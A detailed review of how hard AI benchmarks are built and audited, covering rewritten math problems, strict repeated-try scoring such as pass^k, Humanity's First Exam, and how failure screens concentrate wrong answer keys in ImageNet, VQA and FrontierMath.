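Many of the errors came from incomplete answers. Models correctly answered 31.2% of the questions with one correct option and 12.4% of those with several. In a puzzle about which cars may drive on which days, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the day correctly and noted in its reasoning that three options were true, but gave only one. The instructions told it to select all the correct options, so this is a real failure, though more of completeness than of logic. Models trained mostly on tests with one correct answer per question may be especially prone to it.

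Liu and colleagues say that the transformed labels are valid by construction. This is true only if every wrong option in the original question is plainly false, but many exam questions ask for the best option. In one, a scholar argues that smoking and drinking may not shorten life, because some ethnic groups that avoid both die younger than groups that don't. The task is to pick the statement that best challenges this argument. The correct answer is statement II, that the abstaining groups also eat a monotonous, very high-calorie diet. Statement III is that smoking and drinking are major causes of lung and liver cancer, the two leading causes of death.

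LogiHard treats III as simply false, so it counts "neither III nor IV" as correct. Claude judged that III also challenges the argument, so it did not select that option and lost the point. Claude's reading is reasonable, because III is still an objection even if it is only the second-best one, but Liu and colleagues present the answer as the typical failure to find all the correct options. They do not report how many of the 539 questions have this problem. The high human scores suggest that most of the questions people saw were answerable, but they saw only 30.

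### Computing the answer to a changed problem

Cheng and colleagues, whose VeRA method produced the fresh AIME problems, also used it to write harder ones. In this mode, called VeRA-H, GPT-5 changes the calculation itself and writes a program that solves the new problem. In the triangle problem from AIME, for instance, the lines *IA* and *OI* no longer have to be perpendicular. If the angle at *I* between them is θ, the law of cosines gives

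IA = OI × cos θ + √(OI² × cos² θ + 2Rr)

AB × AC = IA² + 4Rr

With *R* = 15, *r* = 5 and θ = 60°, the product is 600. But a correct program can still come with an ambiguous question. Two lines that cross at 60° also form an angle of 120°, and with θ = 120° the product is 375. If the question gives only the angle between the lines, both answers are defensible, and the program returns only one of them.

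Unlike the fresh versions, VeRA-H's problems have no known answer for the program to reproduce, so GPT-5 judges the program's answer twice and slightly altered answers three times, with no label showing which is which. A problem passes if at least four of the five verdicts are right. In the runs on Beyond-AIME, this check rejected 44.0% of the problems whose programs had worked.

Experts then audited the results and accepted 75.4% of the 2,299 harder problems at first and 95.1% after repairs, whereas every fresh version they checked passed. The faults included questions with two possible readings, programs that mishandled special cases, and values that made a problem trivial.

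VeRA-H Pro adds a selection step in which GPT-5 writes up to five candidates for each original problem and picks the one it considers hardest. The table shows, in percent, average accuracy across 16 models on the audited problems and the share of each set that passed the first audit. AIME-2024-II has 14 problems from one of the 2024 exams, and AMO-Bench is a set of olympiad problems chosen to challenge strong models.

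| Source | Original | VeRA-H | VeRA-H Pro | VeRA-H passed at first | VeRA-H Pro passed at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024-II | 84.91 | 68.71 | 58.57 | 90.0 | 78.6 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34 | 59.45 | 55.02 | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| AMO-Bench | 31.75 | 44.56 | 40.16 | 63.5 | 54.0 |

The last two columns show the conflict between difficulty and reliability. New problems were faulty more often when the original problems were harder, and selecting the hardest candidates raised the fault rate on every source. Without the audit, some of the added difficulty would have come from faulty problems.

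On the 14 AIME-2024-II problems, accuracy fell from 84.91% to 68.71% with VeRA-H. Most of that drop could be due to lost familiarity, because accuracy on the full AIME 2024 set fell to a similar level, 70.25%, on new versions that kept the original calculation. The selection step in VeRA-H Pro lowered accuracy by a further ten points, to 58.57%.

Three of the 14 problems also account for much of the low VeRA-H Pro score. The experts rejected these three at first, and no model solved any of them before or after the repair, which lowered every model's score by 21.4 points. Average accuracy on the other 11 is about 74.5%, and GPT-5, which wrote and selected the problems, got all 11 right on every attempt. The repaired problems may be correct and simply very hard, but with so few problems the result depends heavily on them.

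### Why the olympiad problems became easier

On AMO-Bench, the attempt to make problems harder had the opposite effect, and accuracy rose from 31.75% to 44.56%. Even the hardest candidates were easier than the originals. Cheng and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- **Regression to the mean.** AMO-Bench's builders had chosen problems that strong models found difficult. Rewritten versions did not go through the same selection, so on average they are less extreme.
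- **Computable answers.** A program must be able to find every answer. Olympiad problems often depend on one clever insight, but the rewritten versions tend to use values small enough for a program, or a model, to work through all the cases.
- **The answer check.** GPT-5 must be able to tell the right answer from nearby wrong ones. It is least likely to manage this on the hardest problems, so the check removes them.

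The first reason would apply to almost any rewriting of a selected set, whereas the other two come from the need for a reliable label. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much each contributes.

They also found a pattern across all their sources, including a set of older AIME problems. Accuracy on the new problems roughly followed a straight line:

VeRA-H accuracy ≈ 30 + 0.47 × original accuracy

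The two accuracies are equal at about 57%. Problems that models solved more often than this became harder, and those they solved less often became easier. Cheng and colleagues call this point the certifiable difficulty level. It is the accuracy at which problems tend to settle when a program must compute the answer and a judge must be able to check it. The level is 47.5% for VeRA-H Pro.

The idea fits the AMO-Bench result, but the evidence for a fixed level is weak. The line is based on four sources, and the one for VeRA-H Pro on three. Regression to the mean would produce a similar slope even if every label were easy to check. The level also depends on which models are tested, because stronger models would score higher on the same problems. It is safer to read 57% as a description of what GPT-5 could write and check for these 16 models. VeRA-H is therefore useful mainly for benchmarks that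 models have nearly saturated.

Better checking might raise the limit. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. Only 55.1% of the answers that a single judge accepted were correct. When five copies of the model with different instructions debated each answer, 92.5% of the answers they accepted were correct, and they also accepted more of the correct answers. The debate took up to 25 model calls per answer, compared with one for the single judge, and still rejected about a third of the correct answers.

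## Can the scoring be made stricter instead of the questions?

Stricter scoring avoids much of the work of checking new labels, because the questions stay the same. Evaluators usually ask the model each question several times and give credit only if every answer is right.

### Two ways to count repeated tries

Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. For a single question, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

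pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The first measure suits tasks like programming, where automatic tests can pick out the one program that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second for tasks like customer service, where a model must handle the same request correctly every time.

At 97% accuracy per try, the chance of 16 successes in a row is 0.97^16, or about 61%. For 50 tries it is 22%, and for 100 it is 5%. The model is the same in each case, so a pass^k score means little without knowing *k*.

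To estimate pass^k from *n* tries with *c* successes, researchers look at every possible group of *k* tries and count the groups without a failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If a model succeeds in five of six tries and *k* is 4, there are 15 possible groups of four tries, and five contain no failure, so the estimate is 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 48%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

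### Why sixteen tries are not sixteen coin tosses

The 61% figure assumes that the model has the same 97% chance on every question. In practice, a model gets some questions right almost every time and others almost never, so one success on a question makes another more likely. Three imaginary models with the same average accuracy show how much this matters (all figures in percent):

| Where the 97% comes from | One try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
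|---|---|---|---|
| A 97% chance on every question | 97 | 100 | 61 |
| 90% of questions always right, the rest right 70% of the time | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| 97% of questions always right, the rest never | 97 | 97 | 97 |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when tries share something that affects their chance of success, such as the difficulty of the task or the wording of the prompt, pass^k is higher and pass@k is lower than formulas that assume independent tries predict. Milletarì and Kundu therefore recommend computing both measures for each task and then averaging, rather than applying the formulas to the overall accuracy.

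Requiring a model to succeed on every one of several tries can lower its score greatly. On the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single tries, but all eight tries succeeded only about 25% of the time. If the tries had been independent, that second figure would have been about 2%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks that each model tried 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of single tries. Twenty independent tries at that rate would almost never all succeed, yet its pass^20 was 46.89%. That figure is somewhat generous because it uses the shortcut, which counts a task solved 19 times out of 20 as 36% solved instead of zero. Other models were much less consistent. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' pass^3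 scores were also only a third to a half of their pass@3 scores.

### How Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) applied strict scoring to questions that most people find easy. For one prompt, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that change its details but require the same skill.

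The team selected the prompts in six steps:

1. **Screen the seeds.** Five models tried each new seed four times. The team kept it only if at least one model made at least one mistake.
2. **Judge the failure.** Reviewers kept seeds that were simple, relatable and had "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. This left 321.
3. **Add variants.** Writers produced four variants of each seed, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it at least once. They managed this for 315 seeds.
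4. **Test people.** Four people answered each seed without calculators or web search. The team dropped 64 families whose seed fewer than three of them solved.
5. **Audit.** Reviewers removed 115 of the remaining 251 families because of ambiguous prompts, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task.
6. **Trim.** The team dropped one variant from each family, either one with a flaw or the one that models passed most often.

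The model screen was much milder than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly every model had to fail. If all five models had a 97% chance of answering a seed correctly on each try, there would be a 46% chance of at least one wrong answer in their 20 combined tries. GPT-5.5, one of the five, later scored 84.5% on the finished benchmark.

Kelly and colleagues then gave each prompt six times to each of 18 models, without tools, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the answers. Their main measure, family pass^4, is the probability that four tries at each of a family's four prompts all succeed. They calculate it by multiplying the four prompts' pass^4 values. One failure in a family's 24 tries lowers its score from 100% to 33%. Three failures on the same prompt lower it to zero, even if the model got the other 21 tries right.

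The table gives the scores of the top five models and two others, in percent:

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
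| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. If all sixteen tries were independent, their average accuracy would have given about 60%. The real figure is higher because these models usually give the same verdict on a prompt every time, so passing four tries is not much harder than passing one. But failures on different prompts in a family are nearly independent. Gemini 4 Carbon passed all four tries on 93.8% of prompts and passed 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if the prompts were fully independent.

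The stricter scoring created headroom and separated the leaders a little better. On single tries, the gap between the first and fifth models was 2.2 points, about the same as its margin of error. On the strict measure, the gap was 11.9 points, with a margin of error of about 7.7.

### What went wrong

Across the 18 models, 5,823 attempts failed. Of these, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, 2% hit the output limit before giving an answer, and 0.1% were technical errors in the test setup.

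About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and overlooked what had changed. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was a near miss, either off by one or with a single wrong element.

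These percentages are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, did the classification, and people only spot-checked it. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, agreed on the cause in 84% of cases but counted fewer near misses (32%).

Longer reasoning helped mainly on text tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks.

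Refusals were rare, but strict scoring amplified their effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its tries, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points, from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the prompts are harmless. Treating every refusal, cut-off answer and technical error as correct would have changed the ranking only by swapping three pairs of adjacent models.

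### Unreliability or magnified slips?

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy hides failures that matter in use. This is plausible for long automated jobs, where one wrong step can spoil the result. Scores that allow many tries can also hide improvements. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on Thinkingbox, its success on single tries rose by 4 to 15 points depending on the type of task, but its pass@20, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds, barely changed.

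But single-try accuracy is enough for many uses. If a shop uses a model with 97% single-try accuracy to handle 1,000 separate requests, it should expect about 30 failures, whether or not they cluster on the same kind of request. If they do cluster, the shop can test for requests that always fail and pass those to a person.

The word "unreliable" also fits some models better than others. GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of at least one success in four tries was 97.9%, and its chance of four successes was 97.5%, so its results hardly varied from try to try. It lost most of its points on about 11 prompts that it almost never solved. The same two figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were 83.6% and 52.6%, so its results varied much more. On average across the models, about half of the lost family score came from prompts that a model failed in all six tries.

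That makes one of the paper's conclusions too strong. Kelly and colleagues say that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because they solve nearly every family at least once. But a family counts as solved after one success in 16 tries at any of its four prompts. A model that always solves three prompts and always fails the fourth would therefore appear fully capable but completely unreliable, when it may be unable to do the fourth.

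Faulty prompts also matter more under strict scoring. A prompt that no model can pass lowers single-try accuracy by 0.18 points and the family score by up to 0.74 points. Ten such prompts in different families could account for nearly all the points GPT-6.2 Astra lost. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It produced 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. The auditors found nothing wrong with that variant, and the models may share a weakness. But people had answered only the seeds, so the variant has no human score.

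There is some evidence that faulty prompts were not a major cause. Claude Fable 5.2 judged that only 3% of the wrong answers might be correct or defensible, which is about as many as one or two prompts would produce if every model failed them on every try. But Claude is not an ideal judge of this, because it scored only 62.4% on the visual families itself.

The human results make the strict scores harder to interpret. People got 90.8% of the final seeds right, less than the top models did on single tries, even though the team had removed the seeds people found hardest. The team did not test people on whole families, let alone four times. A person with a 90.8% chance of answering each of four independent prompts correctly would get all four right only 68% of the time. The exam therefore does not show that people are more consistent than the best models on these tasks.

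### What "shock value" does to the score

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on tasks selected to expose weaknesses, which Kelly and colleagues acknowledge are not a fair sample of everyday requests. They excluded prompts that the screening models always answered correctly and do not report how many there were. Without that number, the score can't be converted into a failure rate for easy tasks in general, so it does not mean that the model fails one in 13 of them. Kelly and colleagues also point out that 16 of the 18 tested models came out after they had finished collecting prompts. This makes it unlikely that the prompts merely capture the quirks of the screening models, though newer models may inherit some of their predecessors' weaknesses.

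The requirement for shock value narrows the selection further, because it favors failures that look surprising, regardless of how often they happen or how much harm they do. Miscounting four mugs seems absurd for a model that can solve research problems, while a small error in a long invoice might not, even though it could cost someone money. The exam is good evidence that the best models still make surprising mistakes, and it can be used to track whether those mistakes become rarer, but it is much weaker evidence of how far to trust a model with ordinary work.

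Future tasks may have the same bias, because Humanity's First Exam launched with a three-week public competition that offered $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

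## Do the hardest questions simply have wrong answer keys?

A failure screen keeps questions that a model appears to get wrong, whether the error is in the model's answer or in the label. As the screen discards sound questions that models can answer, mislabeled questions make up a growing share of those left. Guo calls this effect error enrichment.

### How a small error rate grows

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions in a pool have wrong labels. A model answers 90% of the 950 correctly labeled questions right and never gives the wrong answer listed for any of the other 50. If the builders keep only the questions it was marked wrong on, the benchmark will have 95 hard questions and 50 mislabeled ones, which raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 34%. A better model that gets 98% of the correctly labeled questions right would leave 19 hard questions and the same 50 mislabeled ones, so wrong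 labels would make up 72% of the benchmark.

The general formula takes one step. Let π be the share of wrong labels in a pool of *N* items, *c* the share of those wrongly labelled items that survive the screen, and *f* the share of all items that survive. The screen leaves *fN* items, and *cπN* of them have wrong labels, so the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

θ = cπN / (fN) = πc / f

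In the first case above, θ = 0.05 × 1 / 0.145, or 34%. The error rate rises whenever *c* is larger than *f*, that is, when wrongly labelled items survive more often than items in general.

### What survived on ImageNet

To measure the effect, researchers need a pool whose wrong labels are already known. Guo used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two projects have relabelled independently. ReImageNet's annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, while ReaL's raters accepted or rejected classes suggested by models. Guo counts a label as wrong if its class does not appear in the image. By that rule, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two projects agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images, so there is some doubt about which labels are wrong. The figures below use ReImageNet unless otherwise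 stated.

Guo ran 103 public classifiers on these images. The strictest screen kept an image only if all 66 classifiers in the main group got it wrong. It left 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the total, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had wrong labels (69% according to ReaL). Rearranging the formula gives the share of wrongly labelled images that survived:

c = θf / π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

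For correctly labelled images, the same calculation gives 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, or about 1.7%, so a wrongly labelled image was about 12 times as likely to survive. Most wrongly labelled images still dropped out, because at least one of the 66 classifiers gave the same wrong answer as the label.

Another 26% of the surviving images had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could name something in the picture and still be marked wrong. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object that no classifier could name, which is the kind of image a benchmark builder hopes to find.

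Testing the surviving images again would not have revealed the problem. When Guo gave the same classifiers eight new random views of each one, they produced the original label only 0.7% of the time, as one would expect of very hard images. Guo also tried a standard method of finding label errors, which ranks images by how little confidence classifiers have in the label. Among the same number of images from the top of that ranking, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% had also survived the screen. A strict failure screen therefore detects label errors fairly well, but benchmark builders include the images it selects.

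### Stricter screens, more errors

Guo then varied the number of classifiers that had to fail and the number of views each one received, for a total of 482 screens. What mattered most was how many images were left, and it made less difference how the screen had got there. Each time the number of survivors halved, the share of wrong labels among them grew by a factor of 1.34 if Guo had added models and 1.49 if Guo had added views. For screens that add models, the fitted curve is roughly

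θ ≈ 1.48 × π × f^(−0.419)

Halving *f* multiplies the result by 2^0.419, hence the factor of 1.34. ImageNet-D contains only computer-generated pictures that four models got wrong. Applying the same rule to ImageNet leaves 10.8% of the images, and the curve gives 1.48 × 0.111 × 0.108^(−0.419), or about 42% wrong labels, close to the 41.4% Guo measured.

Better models also filter out more examples. Wrong labels account for 18% of the mistakes of AlexNet, the weakest of the 66 classifiers, and 42% of the mistakes of the most accurate one. A benchmark builder who applies an old filtering method with a current model should therefore expect a higher share of wrong labels than the method's inventors got.

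The curve held up well on two groups of classifiers that Guo had not used to fit it, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points for each. That was a test on new models but the same images. Other screens and other images gave more mixed results:

| Screen | Images left (%) | Wrong labels, measured (%) | Wrong labels, predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
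| ImageNet-A's rule, 200 possible answers | 2.3 | 24.1 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet-A's rule, 1,000 possible answers | 6.9 | 28.1 | 32 |
| All 66 classifiers fail, on ImageNet-V2 | 7.3 | 66.7 | 45.7 |

ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of 10,000 images collected in the same way as ImageNet, with its own human relabelling. The curve was accurate there for a mild screen but far too low for the strictest. It was also too low on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with only 0.8% of labels wrong. The strictest screens there, using the best type of classifier, left between 13 and 36 images, and about half of them had wrong labels. The reason is probably the same as in the invented example at the start. The best of these classifiers misses only 0.8% of the test images, so there are hardly any difficult but correctly labelled pictures to dilute the mislabelled ones.

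The prediction was much too high for ImageNet-A's rule. Under that rule, a classifier chooses among 200 classes instead of 1,000, so it can't mistake an image for one of the other 800. Far fewer images then count as failures, but correctly and wrongly labelled images drop out at about the same rate, so the rule is no better at picking out labelling errors, even though it looks strict.

Guo recommends that before releasing a benchmark, builders run their own screen on ImageNet's relabelled images and publish the error rate among the images that survive. This takes little work and gives a useful warning, but the results above are a reason not to take the exact rate too literally. For a new collection of images, builders also need people to check a sample of those that pass the screen.

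### Two hardened benchmarks without the problem

These replays show what a screening rule lets through, but builders often clean up afterwards. To check ImageNet-A itself, Guo had a volunteer label 200 of its images without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 140 and found 10% of their labels wrong, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. That is about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole, and not clearly higher than the 6.5% for ImageNet images in the 200 classes that ImageNet-A uses. One person's judgments of 140 images are weak evidence, particularly since the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in a set of control images. Still, there is no sign of the excess of wrong labels expected from such a strict rule. Apart from the restricted choice of answers, the likely reason is that ImageNet-A's builders picked clear pictures of a single class by hand after the screen.

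The other exception is AdVQA, a set of questions about photographs that people wrote to fool a model. Guo compared it with VQA v2, an ordinary set of such questions with ten human answers each, and calls an official answer disputed if fewer than five of the ten people gave it. For the question "What is this man doing?", the official answer is "dissecting worm", which two of the ten gave. A model that replied "Examining specimen" got no credit because Guo's scoring accepts only the official answer.

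In VQA v2, 19.2% of the questions have a disputed answer. Among those that six models all failed, 66% do. The ImageNet curve predicted the results of 27 such screens to within 1.6 points on average. Guo expected AdVQA to have a higher rate of disputed answers than VQA v2, but its rate was lower, at 10.5%. AdVQA's builders had shown each question to two other people, with a third to break ties, and kept it only if at least two considered it answerable from the picture. Guo suggested that this check explained the lower rate, but only after seeing the result, and the two sets also have different writers and photographs. The explanation does fit what happened with ImageNet-A.

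Cleaning labels by hand can still leave many errors. ImageNet-Hard's builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet itself, and Guo matched most of those images with their ReImageNet annotations. For 32% of the matched images, none of ImageNet-Hard's accepted answers appears in the picture. The same volunteer found wrong labels in 41% of a sample from the other half, though some of these may be correct labels for objects that nobody could recognise from the photograph. The weighted average of the two figures suggests that about 36% of ImageNet-Hard's labels are wrong.

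### What happens when the labels are corrected

If a third of the labels are wrong, correcting the key could raise the best models' scores a great deal, but the gain depends on how the key is corrected. For the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, Guo first accepted ReImageNet's classes as well as the original label. The best of the 103 classifiers rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. But because the original labels still count as correct, a model can still get credit for naming an object that isn't there.

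Guo then accepted only classes that are in the picture, leaving out images with no ImageNet class. On the remaining images, the same classifier's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, which is not statistically significant. Of its answers previously marked wrong, 26% were now marked right, but 13% of those previously marked right were now marked wrong, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. The classifier had apparently learned to reproduce some of ImageNet's mistakes, perhaps because the training images are mislabelled in similar ways. The ranking of the classifiers changed little, and none of the top ten moved by more than two places.

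A low score on a failure-screened benchmark can therefore contain many undeserved failures and some undeserved successes. To find out how much real difficulty was left, Guo took the images that most of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept only those that both relabelling projects agreed showed the labelled class and nothing else. The 36 classifiers that had played no part in the screen then answered them:

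| Classifiers that had to fail | Images left | Wrong labels (%) | Accuracy on all of these (%) | Verified images | Accuracy on verified images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 38 | 28 | 694 | 50 |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 42 | 22 | 444 | 44 |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 61 | 7 | 41 | 25 |

These classifiers average 79% on the full set of 50,000 images, so the verified images are still hard. The screens find real difficulty but greatly inflate it, since accuracy in the middle row doubles when only verified images count. Part of that gain comes from removing pictures with several objects, which are correctly labeled but unfair in a test that accepts only one answer.

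Verification also shrinks a benchmark. Of the 1,892 images that every classifier misclassified, only 41 passed verification, too few to compare strong models. A builder who wants 1,000 valid items of this kind would need to start with far more than 1,000 candidates.

### Wrong keys, unclear questions and faulty graders

Errors of this kind also occur in tests that require reading and reasoning. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks that combine pictures with text. Twelve models all failed the same 695 questions, and human reviewers confirmed a defect in 27.8% of those, or about 193. The defect could be a wrong key, a question that was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, or a scoring program that failed to recognise a correct answer, for example because the model rounded it differently.

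The share of defects is well below the 61% on ImageNet, although filtering by the 12 models' failures left a similar fraction of the pool (3.0%). One reason may be that some of the 18 sources contain questions that are too hard for current models. ZeroBench, built from questions that all the leading models of the time failed, kept 96% of its items through the whole review.

Another possible reason is that the review missed defects. In building their benchmark from this pool, Yuan and colleagues used simple rules to flag suspicious questions, such as those where most models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. Five models then judged the flagged questions in two rounds, and people reviewed only those that at least three models marked as faulty. A model that can't solve a question will have trouble detecting a wrong key. If the 695 questions went through the same procedure, 27.8%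 is a minimum.

The full review confirmed 1,569 defective questions. Every model had failed at most 193 of these, so at least seven in eight were questions that some model had answered correctly. The hardest questions have the highest rate of defects, but a benchmark builder who checks only those will miss most of the defective questions.

Faulty grading can also make a hard benchmark look harder than it is. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had a mathematician review all 4,428 olympiad mathematics problems in Omni-MATH. They edited 14.6% of the problems and marked 5.6% as unsuitable for automatic scoring. Some referred to a missing diagram, and others asked for a proof when the answer key contained only something like "Yes, proven".

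On the remaining problems, Ballon and colleagues compared two language models as judges of whether an answer matches the key. For one of the five models they tested, the benchmark's original judge gave a score 3.3 points lower than the newer judge, GPT-5 mini, on the easiest problems and 12 points lower on the hardest. Mathematicians then checked 100 of the cases in which the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Excluding cases where the problem itself was faulty, the original judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. It usually failed to recognize that two expressions were equal, which is harder when the answer is a complicated formula.

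In 14 of the 100 cases, the answer key or the problem itself was flawed. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals, but (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a general description that covers every such pair, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to trust the key.

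### Errors in expert-written exams

Under the formula, a low rate of honest mistakes could lead to the roughly 15% of answers that experts dispute in Humanity's Last Exam, though a disputed answer isn't always wrong. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts got past the models, so *f* was roughly 19%. On a short-answer question, a model will almost never match a wrong key by accident, so *c* is close to 1. If only 3% of all attempts had wrong keys, then about 16% (0.03 / 0.19) of those that reached the reviewers would have had them.

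This is only a rough illustration, since contributors could try several versions of the same question. The rate of faulty questions among drafts was probably higher than 3%, because reviewers presumably removed some of them.

FrontierMath had a much larger problem with errors, and enrichment probably isn't the main explanation. The research group Epoch AI maintains this collection of original mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days, with funding from OpenAI. Mathematicians reviewed every problem before release, and Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one in 20 had an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the final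 share of problems with errors at 42%.

The benchmark has two parts, Tiers 1 to 3 and the more difficult Tier 4. According to the list of changes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the numbers were:

| Part | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38 |

Models' failures did influence the choice of Tier 4 problems. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that mathematicians could earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Epoch AI also invited several dozen mathematicians to a weekend symposium to strengthen their problems against the methods models were then using. For the easier tiers, Epoch AI describes a peer review of correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, but it is unclear whether models' failures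 also influenced which problems were chosen.

If selecting for failure had been the main source of errors, Tier 4 should have had a clearly higher error rate. Its rate was slightly lower, though with only 50 problems the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI removed a much larger share of Tier 4 (14% against under 2%), so the faults there may have been harder to repair. The simplest explanation for the overall error rate is that people make mistakes when they write problems this hard, and a reviewer who doesn't spend days on a solution will not catch them. Epoch AI found most of the errors only once models were good enough to help check the problems.

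According to Epoch AI, the correction raised all scores and left the ranking of models similar. Claude Fable 5, the new leader, scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The best single run Epoch AI had seen by October 2025 scored 29%, but much of the increase since then is due to better models.

The errors may also have distorted estimates of what models could ever do on the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI later found no error in 58% of the problems. The close match may be a coincidence, since some errors would not have stopped a model from reaching the expected answer. But for some of the problems that looked out of reach, the grader probably would not have accepted any correct answer.

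A smaller correction in January 2026 shows how such errors affect individual models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem and that the text of another was wrong. Five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained credit for the first problem. Epoch AI gave the corrected second problem to every model that had scored above 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Each problem was worth about two percentage points, so GPT-5.2 Pro, which gained credit for both, had been scoring about four points too low. The errors didn't lower the scores of weaker models, because those models couldn't solve either problem.

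### Finding suspect questions by statistics

Checking every question with specialists is expensive, so it helps to know where to look first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, do this with item response theory, which AdvScore also uses. They add a lower and an upper limit to the curve for each question:

p = low + (high − low) / (1 + exp(−γ × (skill − difficulty)))

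Here *p* is the probability that a model's answer matches the label, and *low* and *high* are the values it approaches for very weak and very strong models. On a sound question, *high* should be close to 1, however difficult the question is. If the label is wrong, the strongest models should match it less often than weak ones do. For example, if weak models choose the labeled answer to a two-option question about half the time and the best models almost never do, the label is probably wrong.

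Land and Bikel therefore fit the curve to each question twice, once with *high* fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compare how well each version explains the results:

Δ = fit(high = 0) − fit(high = 1)

The fit is the average log-likelihood per model, a standard measure of how probable the observed answers are under a given curve. A question is suspect if its Δ is positive, and more suspect the larger Δ is.

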